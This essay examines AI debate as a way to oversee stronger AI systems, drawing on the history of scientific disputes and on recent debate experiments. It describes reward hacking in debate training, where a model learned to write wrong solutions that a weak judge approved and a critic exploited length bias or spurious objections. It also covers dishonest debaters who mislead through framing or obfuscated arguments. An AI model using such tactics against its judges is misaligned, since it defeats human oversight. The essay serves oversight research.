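# How scientific disputes were settled, and which of those methods a judge of AI debates can use

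## How scientific disputes end, and what an AI debate judge has to work with

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge who knows less than either picks the winner, and developers train the systems on the verdicts. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that two well-matched opponents would expose each other's errors, so that a judge could recognise the right answer without being able to find it alone.

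Alfred Wegener argued from 1912 onwards that the continents move. He was right, but most geologists went on rejecting the claim until the 1960s, though they had heard his case and answered it at length. They were experts with decades to think, so their mistake gives some reason to doubt that a layperson with a short transcript of two AIs debating would do better.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the debate game has five steps:

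1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater wins exactly as much as the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge sees only one path through the tree of all possible arguments, not a full comparison of the two places. But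 because each debater attacks the other's weakest point, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper's game lets both debaters defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign an honest debater to the correct answer and a dishonest one to a wrong answer, because this tests the central claim directly.

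The theoretical case for debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem demands. The analogy treats the judge as a fast procedure H that checks a statement and returns true or false. Alone, the judge can answer only questions q that H(q) decides directly. If one debater may supply a supporting statement x, the judge can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfect play lets the judge answer every question in the class PSPACE, which contains all problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs.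 One method is bisection, in which the debaters repeatedly halve a long computation until they disagree about a single step that the judge can check.

That is a strong result, though Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Human judges make mistakes that H does not, and real debaters do not play perfectly. Another restriction matters more for science. The theorem covers only questions whose answers can be calculated from the question itself, though the calculation may be enormous. Finding out whether a drug works or how old a rock is also requires observation.

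### What the judge has

Suppose a coin lies under somebody's hand and the debaters disagree about which side is up. The honest debater says heads and the dishonest one says tails, and each can add a plausible account of how the coin spun, but the judge has no way to check either account. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They said that debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and that whatever the debaters do reveal must be something that cannot be a lie. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. Admitting ignorance is the honest answer when the coin stays covered, but debate becomes worthless if claiming that nobody can know always wins.

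In their one formal experiment, a judge usually reached the right answer from a small amount of genuine evidence. Two programs debated which digit appeared in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the programs could see the image. One defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns uncovering single pixels for the judge. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. From six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. When the judge kept all ten options and the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest program still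 won 74.4% of the time.

The liar in this game could show only real pixels, but it still won on about one image in nine by choosing which ones to show. It won mostly on particular digits, such as a 5 it could pass off as an 8, or a 4 it could pass off as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let debaters uncover only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

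Verified evidence, which the rules of the debate guarantee to be genuine, can also deter false claims even when no one uses it. In an informal game with human players, each debater could reveal one pixel of a photograph of a cat or a dog. If Alice makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, her opponent Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect concedes that her claim is true.

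Outside such toy settings the judge usually has less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Each human judge read one debate, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so the judge had at most 600 words to go on. Unlike in some earlier experiments, the debaters had no hidden source text to quote as proof. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but more than four in ten judges still had the wrong answer.

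A training run may need too many verdicts for people to judge every debate, even at a few minutes each. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. In practice, then, the judge is often a model that imitates a layperson's quick verdict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a developer might argue from debate training to the safety of a system. It lists reliable human judgement among the assumptions that the argument needs. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

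### How disputes have ended

Geologists did not change their minds about the continents because somebody finally put Wegener's case well. They changed them when new evidence arrived, much of it from the sea floor. Other disputes over true but implausible claims also ended through something besides argument, and the endings fall roughly into six kinds:

- Somebody calculated or simulated what the claim implied, in a form that sceptics could check.
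- Independent lines of evidence accumulated until no single error could explain them all.
- Somebody ran an experiment for which the rival claims implied different results.
- A new instrument let people observe what they had only been able to infer.
- One side announced a result in advance that the other side thought unlikely, and the result came in.
- The sceptics retired or died, and younger scientists without their commitments took their place.

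In real cases these endings overlap, and scientists kept arguing throughout. But some endings, such as an experiment, can settle a dispute because they bear on whether the claim is true, while others, such as a retirement, can end it without adding any facts.

Scholars who study scientific controversies call the end of a dispute "closure", and they have long worried that the word is ambiguous. Engelhardt and Caplan edited the standard collection on the subject, *Scientific controversies* (1987). Their introduction, *Patterns of controversy and closure* (1987), begins from the usual expectation that facts and rigorous reasoning about them will resolve a scientific dispute. In the volume's first chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp objected that the word covers both disputes that end in a final resolution and disputes that stop short of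 either resolution or truth. He also insisted that closure is an outcome, so one still has to ask which process produced it.

Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, describes Beauchamp's five kinds of closure. A dispute may close because one side has a sound argument, because the parties reach a consensus that falls short of proof, because a procedure designed beforehand has run its course, because people lose interest (which Beauchamp called natural death), or because the parties negotiate an ending that suits them. Only the first kind ties the ending closely to the truth. An AI debate closes by procedure, since the judge gives a verdict when the turns run out, even if the argument is unresolved. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement as a partial check. If every new statement is still changing that opinion at the end, the debate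 has stopped without converging.

Vallverdú's own case study, of the artificial sweetener saccharin, shows that a dispute can end for reasons that have little to do with evidence. European governments banned saccharin while their sugar industries campaigned against it. They allowed it again when sugar ran short in both world wars and restored the bans between the wars. The US Food and Drug Administration banned a related sweetener, cyclamate, in 1969, and three days later the Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing to do the same. Many European countries followed without running their own tests, which Vallverdú calls mimetic closure. Counting each ban as a separate finding would mean counting one American decision many times.

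People can also disagree about which kind of closure ended a dispute. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control or ease cancer. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran randomised trials in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards (1995), in a handbook chapter on the study of controversies, describe how different schools of social science would explain what followed. One explanation is that the trials refuted the claim and only stubbornness kept the dispute going. Another is that the Mayo researchers tested vitamin C according to their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the medical profession then ended the dispute by denying Pauling a platform and blocking further trials. Martin and Richards lean towards the second explanation. Two negative randomised trials are much better evidence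 than they allow, but their account shows that experts can stop arguing about a claim without having tested it fairly. A debater could present the end of the argument to a judge as if it showed that the test was fair.

A dispute is settled when the competent community stops contesting it, and it is correctly decided when the winning claim is true. Most of the famous cases are famous because the truth won in the end, so they show that a method can work but are weak evidence of how often it settles a dispute on the wrong answer. The truth is also not always one of the two original positions. *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge* (Rudwick, 2016) describes a dispute in which about a dozen leading geologists moved, partly day by day, from a confusion of interpretations to a consensus that was a victory for neither of the original sides. A judge who must choose between two assigned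 answers cannot reach that kind of outcome.

### Four questions for each method

A judge can use each of the six ways of ending a dispute only if it is practical in a debate, which depends on what it requires. To see how a covered coin landed, someone has to lift the hand. A new instrument may take years of engineering, and a simulation needs equations that both sides accept.

Whether a test gives the judge evidence depends on who runs it. If a debater looks at the coin under the hand and reports heads, the judge has only another assertion. The judge has evidence if the protocol has a trusted third party look, or has a program log the result where neither debater can alter it.

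Wegener's proposal of continental drift took half a century to gain general acceptance, but a judge of an AI debate has minutes. A slow method of settling disputes can still help if someone completed it before the debate began and the debate's rules allow the record as evidence. Otherwise, it can at best correct the verdict later.

The hardest question is how a dishonest debater could fake the method, because a rule against false evidence covers only part of the problem. The liar in the digit game never showed a false pixel. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns more broadly that a judge can verify the right claim and still interpret the evidence in a slanted way, because truthful evidence can mislead through its framing. Long chains of reasoning create a different opening, the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater has the computing power to find.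 Under the classic rules, as Buhl and colleagues explain, a debater who cannot point to the flaw in an opponent's argument loses, so an honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument even after rightly suspecting that it is wrong.

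## How far argument alone moves a judge who starts out wrong

If the judge already believes the false answer, the dishonest debater can open by agreeing with the judge, without slanting evidence or hiding an error. The honest debater may then have no argument that works, which Irving and colleagues listed among their reasons to worry about debate.

Psychologists call this weakness belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true rather than by whether the reasoning holds. For example, the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things is invalid, because the same steps would prove that a steam engine, which also needs water, is alive. It still sounds fine because everybody knows that roses are alive. People also make the reverse error of rejecting sound reasoning because they don't believe its conclusion,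 and this does more harm to a true but implausible claim.

Debate is vulnerable to belief bias because it follows a single line of argument, so the honest debater may rest its case on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues argued that, in theory, once a judge's ability passes some threshold, the only practical limit is the debaters' ability. They didn't know whether people pass it. In case people don't, they suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, or at least finding out which questions people judge badly. The wording of the judge's instructions may also help, since people can score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge rather than belief. Debaters trained to win would learn to influence the judge's prejudices, which helps the honest debater only if belief bias is easier to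 reduce than to amplify.

### Judges who know little about the topic

Carro and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this. They used ten little-known developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten specific questions about each. Each development had a true and a false general claim, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and each question had a true and a false answer to match. For the question about American policy in the 1970s, the true answer was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false answer was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

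Carro and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and told them not to look anything up. Participants first said which general claim they believed, then answered a specific question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate about that question, they answered and rated again. Recording the first answer helps separate what each person learned from the debate from what they already knew. The researchers kept 507 responses across five experiments. In the experiments with a single judge, 92 people read a debate and 80 took part in a consultancy, in which one AI argued for one of the two answers and the participant could question it.

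Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. In the consultancy group, where each person talked to a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The debate result is less impressive in absolute terms. Only 53 of the 92 judges ended up right, and a coin tossed 92 times lands heads at least that often about one time in eleven. The debate group had also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Judges who began with the false general claim went from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, so most were still wrong on the specific question after reading the debate.

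One of the transcripts shows why. The honest debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban had shut it out of profitable routes. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The reply is silly if you know that Concorde flew, but it's a good argument to a reader who thinks it never did. Nothing in the transcript could change that reader's mind, because both debaters only make assertions.

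Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting a judge on one question helps on a related one. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one about the same development. On the second question 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but with the margin of error the 58.4% could be anywhere from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing.

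The dataset calls for caution, partly because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. Their answer key counts as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. An informed sceptic could dispute that, since nobody has printed a working replacement heart or kidney. The questions are also simple ones about what has happened and don't require a long chain of reasoning. And the judges didn't hold their wrong beliefs strongly, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100 before the debate. A geologist who had taught for decades that continents stay put would have been far more certain.

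### Judges with stronger views

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on a topic about which people do have convictions. They screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had already checked against the scientific literature. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions in each of three rounds.

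Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Sceptical and mainstream judges each gained about seven points from debate. But the sceptics had started at 62.0% and the mainstream judges at 64.2%, so a sceptical outlook barely affected how people answered the specific claims. The study is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect on whether debate can overturn a false worldview.

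The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less often they switched to the right one after a debate. Judges with low initial confidence (under 40 out of 100) switched 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for those with moderate confidence and 33.3% for those with high confidence (over 70).

Both studies published enough data to calculate how many judges changed their minds in each direction. Rahman and colleagues' data allow this only for the mainstream judges, so the table leaves out the sceptics.

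| Human judges | Right before | Right after | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
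| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |

Debate was no better than a lone adviser at correcting people who started out wrong. In both studies its whole advantage, shown in the last column, was that far fewer people who had been right were talked out of it. That makes sense, since a lone adviser who is wrong meets no opposition. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges often gave way to the lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. They gave up a right answer about half the time when the adviser wrongly contradicted them, and switched to the right answer about three times in four when it correctly contradicted them.

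Debate mostly helped these judges keep their correct beliefs. That is little use to someone who starts with a false one, as the experts did in the scientific disputes considered here.

The table also suggests that, if the protocol records the judge's opinion beforehand, a developer may learn more from a change of mind after a debate than from the verdict. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, 23 people changed their answer, 19 of them to the right one. After consultancy, 34 people changed their answer, 16 of them to the right one. These numbers are small, though, and nobody has trained debaters against a rule based on changes of mind.

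### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Developers can discard verdicts in which the judge reported low confidence after the debate. Carro and colleagues tested this on the pooled verdicts of their debate judges and people from their group experiments. Without a filter, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%, and a threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0%.

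The stricter threshold kept only 27.6% of the judgments, so a developer would need three to four debates per usable verdict. One in four of those verdicts would still be wrong. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point, which suggests that stricter filtering won't help much more.

A judge's confidence is a useful signal only if it comes from knowledge, and a persuader can produce confidence without supplying any. In the consultancy experiment, confidence rose sharply without any gain in accuracy. Rahman and colleagues found a milder form of the same weakness. They measured their judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is based on how far stated probabilities fall from what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was much more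 reliable after debate than after consultancy, but only slightly more informative than always saying 50%. They were most overconfident above 80 out of 100, which is the range the filter keeps. If developers rewarded debaters only for confident verdicts, the dishonest debater would try to make the judge confident in the wrong answer.

Carro and colleagues also got somewhat better results by combining the votes of three judges, though they started from the same modest baseline.

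### AI judges

Language models are the likelier judges in large-scale training, and for them the evidence is more mixed. Debate looked promising in experiments where the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but the quotations gave the judge evidence as well as argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debates without this advantage. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did little better than asking the judge model directly, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

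The 2026 results are similar. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, was right 85.3% of the time before Carro and colleagues' debates and 79.0% after. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so to get judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or a false general belief into the model's instructions. Debate moved both groups of Claude Sonnet 4 judges slightly further in the direction they already leaned. Those with a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while those with a true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%. Those two shifts could be chance, but when the judges answered a different question about the same topic after the debate, the false-belief group fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, which is harder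 to dismiss as chance. GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. That was the largest correction in any of the commercial models, but it still left about four in five judges wrong.

Instructing a judge to hold a belief doesn't reproduce real belief well. Carro and colleagues' prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may simply have followed the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

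Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacked and least when the judge has to revise an existing belief. That would explain why their human judges, who had mostly never heard of the topics, gained more than models that had seen the facts in training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add a second condition. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so there was no hidden evidence to reveal.

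Elasky and colleagues measured success with macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In one of the failed pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss-20B as judge, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge started to report what the critic said instead of working through the problem.

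Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But the successful judges could check the critic's claims themselves, which the readers of the Concorde debate couldn't. When a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input. The critic only points to evidence the judge already had. Later speeches made little difference in the successful pairs, where judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange at least 94% of the time.

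### Debaters trained to win

None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. The 2018 proposal includes this training, so a judge would face debaters that had practised exploiting its weaknesses many thousands of times.

The danger is reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Zachary Kenton, who also led the 2024 study, worked with a team at Google DeepMind on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

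When the model wrote solutions for the judge to approve, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed high as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

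This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless the players are restricted. The researchers also used the correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge. It learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change.

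Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and Kenton and colleagues compare the two. In the Wells experiment, solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Among other differences, Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led the Wells group to handicap the model by limiting how long it could reason. It isn't clear which difference mattered most. But together the experiments show that a trained system can give better answers while its judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that even a word limit can affect which side gains.

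Human judges may be no safer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to compare AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. They were still more persuasive after the experts were coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

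That study was about persuasion, which doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth, and its AI systems didn't face an opponent of equal skill, as they would in a debate. But a judge who can't check facts can easily mistake a mass of them for evidence, and short turns remove much of the advantage a debater gains by listing many facts. Carro and colleagues set a 100-word limit to hold readers' attention, and it may also have protected the judges from this mistake.

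### The baseline for other methods

A verdict can be compared with other kinds of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is. If a judge is equally reliable whichever answer is true, a verdict at 57.6% accuracy is 57.6 / 42.4, or about 1.4, times as probable when the answer it favors is true as when that answer is false. The ratio is 2.3 at the 70.1% accuracy that Rahman and colleagues' judges reached, and 3 at the 75.0% that remains under the strictest confidence filter.

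Suppose a well-informed outsider would give an implausible claim one chance in twenty, or odds of 1 to 19. A verdict in its favour with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 raises the chance to about 7%, and a ratio of 3 raises it to about 14%. Even these figures are generous, because a judge who finds the claim implausible isn't equally reliable in both directions. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who began with the false general claim were right after the debate in 20 of 45 cases (44.4%). Taken at face value, their verdicts have a ratio of 0.8 and count slightly against the answer they favour, though the result is also compatible with guessing.

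How much argument can do therefore depends on whether the deciding facts are in front of the judge. If they are, as in a program or a puzzle, a good critic can point to the flaw and a diligent judge can confirm it. If they aren't, the honest debater can only assert them, and on this evidence roughly a third to two-fifths of the people who start out wrong will believe the assertion. To bring the one-in-twenty claim up to even odds, the judge would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19.

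## Simulation, calculation and machine-checked proof

A calculation that the judge can repeat is strong evidence. It takes minutes, needs no new observations, and gives the same result whichever debater proposes it.

The Monty Hall puzzle is the familiar case. A car stands behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to show a goat and offers to let you switch. Switching wins two times in three, because your first pick is wrong two times in three. Most people think it makes no difference, and when the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained the correct answer in 1990, many readers insisted that she was wrong. Any of them could have checked her answer by playing a hundred rounds with a friend and three playing cards.

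### The hot hand

Basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this by asking 26 players from Cornell University's teams to take 100 shots each, from a distance at which each player would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a "cognitive illusion".

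Most psychologists and economists accepted the finding for the next thirty years. Daniel Kahneman, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein repeated it in popular books, while players and coaches went on rejecting it. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, the economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) then identified a mistake in the 1985 comparison. Gilovich and colleagues had assumed that a shooter with a constant 50% chance would, on average, do equally well after three hits and after three misses. That assumption is false, although it seems too obvious to need checking.

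You can see why with a coin. Toss a fair coin three times, write down each toss that comes straight after a head, and work out the share of heads among the tosses you wrote down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Three tosses | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
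| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have a share, and these add up to 2½, so the average is 2½ / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

Each toss after a head still has a 50% chance of being a head. The average is below 50% because every sequence counts equally, however many of its tosses follow a head. HHH has two heads that follow a head and THH has only one, yet each adds 1 to the total.

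Gilovich and colleagues calculated percentages for each player and then averaged them across players, so their measure had the same bias, which is larger for longer streaks. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a shooter with a constant 50% chance of scoring, taking 100 shots, would on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. A small gap in the other direction in the real data was therefore a sign of streakiness.

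One of the 26 players never hit three in a row. For the other 25, the average gap between shooting percentage after three hits and after three misses was 3 points before the correction and 13 points after it, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points. With the correction, 19 of the 25 players did better after three hits than after three misses. Miller and Sanjurjo confirmed the result without their correction formula. They took each player's hits and misses, considered every possible order, and calculated how often a random order would give a gap as large as the real one.

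The bias also explains why a later study of Olympic players seemed to confirm the 1985 result. Each player took only 40 shots, and the average gap was −2 points. In a series that short, the bias is about −20 points, so the corrected gap is about +18.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) posted the first version of their paper on 7 July 2015, thirty years after the original study. That September, Rinott and Bar-Hillel (2015) published a simpler explanation of the bias and noted that the old result had survived three decades of often sceptical research. The correction needed no new data or technology, since the eight sequences can be written out by hand and a 1985 computer could have shuffled the shots.

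The statistician Andrew Gelman changed his mind after Miller visited his office, and the next day he published *hey guess what there really is a hot hand* (2015). It included a few lines of code that simulated a million sequences of four coin tosses and gave an average share of 0.41. A year earlier he had written that hot-hand effects were probably around 2 percentage points.

Nobody checked for thirty years because few people test an assumption they are certain of. Miller and Sanjurjo found that nearly all the researchers and students they asked were sure the average share must equal the coin's true probability, and compared this conviction to the arguments over Monty Hall. A debate could do better than the scientific community did here, because a debater who must break the opponent's case to win has a good reason to test assumptions that colleagues let pass. If one did, the judge would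 only have to look at eight rows to check the result.

### Narrowing a long calculation to one step

Most scientific calculations have far more than eight rows. Bisection lets a judge check a long calculation without reading all of it, as Irving and colleagues showed with the task of counting prime numbers.

There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She must also state how many lie between 1 and 500 and how many between 501 and 1,000, and her two figures must add up to 169. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings one number is left, say 901, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. Bob replies that 901 is 17 times 53. To settle the dispute, the judge has to check only some addition and one multiplication.

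Debaters can treat a simulation in the same way. Alice states the condition of the simulated system after 500,000 steps and after a million, and Bob names the half that contains a mistake. They keep halving that part, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If every statement Alice makes is true, Bob has no mistake to find and loses.

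The judge must be able to read the state of the system at each halving, which is easy when the state is one number but infeasible when it is the condition of the whole atmosphere. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the judge's work grows with the size of the state times the logarithm of the number of steps. The approach is called "doubly-efficient" because the honest debater's work is also limited, to little more than running the calculation itself requires.

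Cross-examination handles large states better. Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that part. Alice can't change the calculation after Bob has spoken.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge needs to read. They treat the computation being debated as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, such as an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 for which Alice wrote 1 instead of 0. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs.

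For a circuit with s gates, the number of bits the judge reads is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the gate's number and 3 for the values, which is less than three typed characters. The bound can't fall much further, because if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits under any protocol.

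This count includes only what the judge reads from the input and the debate. The judge must also know the circuit well enough to tell what the named gate should do. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would require as little of the judge.

Both methods also work only if Bob can find the mistake. For a program this is easy, because Bob can run it himself and find the first line where his record differs from Alice's. For an informal argument, Bob has no second record to compare, which is why an obfuscated argument can succeed.

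### Simulations with random steps

Simple bisection fails when the calculation involves chance. Suppose Alice claims to have simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and got 1,000 heads. Bob can point to any toss, but the judge will find only a head, which is an ordinary result for one toss. Irving and colleagues recognised in 2018 that a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is almost impossible.

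Their first remedy was to fix the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates all its other random numbers. With a fixed seed the simulation always runs the same way, so bisection works again. Irving and colleagues doubted that real debaters could learn to play this game, especially if the system was chaotic, because they assumed debaters would have to predict the simulation. That doubt matters less if debaters can run programs. The protocol can wait until both debaters have committed to a program, then pick a seed and run the program.

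A seed doesn't help when some of the random steps are human judgements. Two raters may disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw, and nobody can rerun a rater. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues contains a protocol for this case, in which the debaters build up the calculation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice.
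3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Bob may stop the debate at any bit and object that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples that one step many times and compares the result with what Alice stated.

If either of the two numbers is truly random, their sum after step 3 is random too. Neither debater can choose the noise alone, so Alice can no longer pick 1,000 heads.

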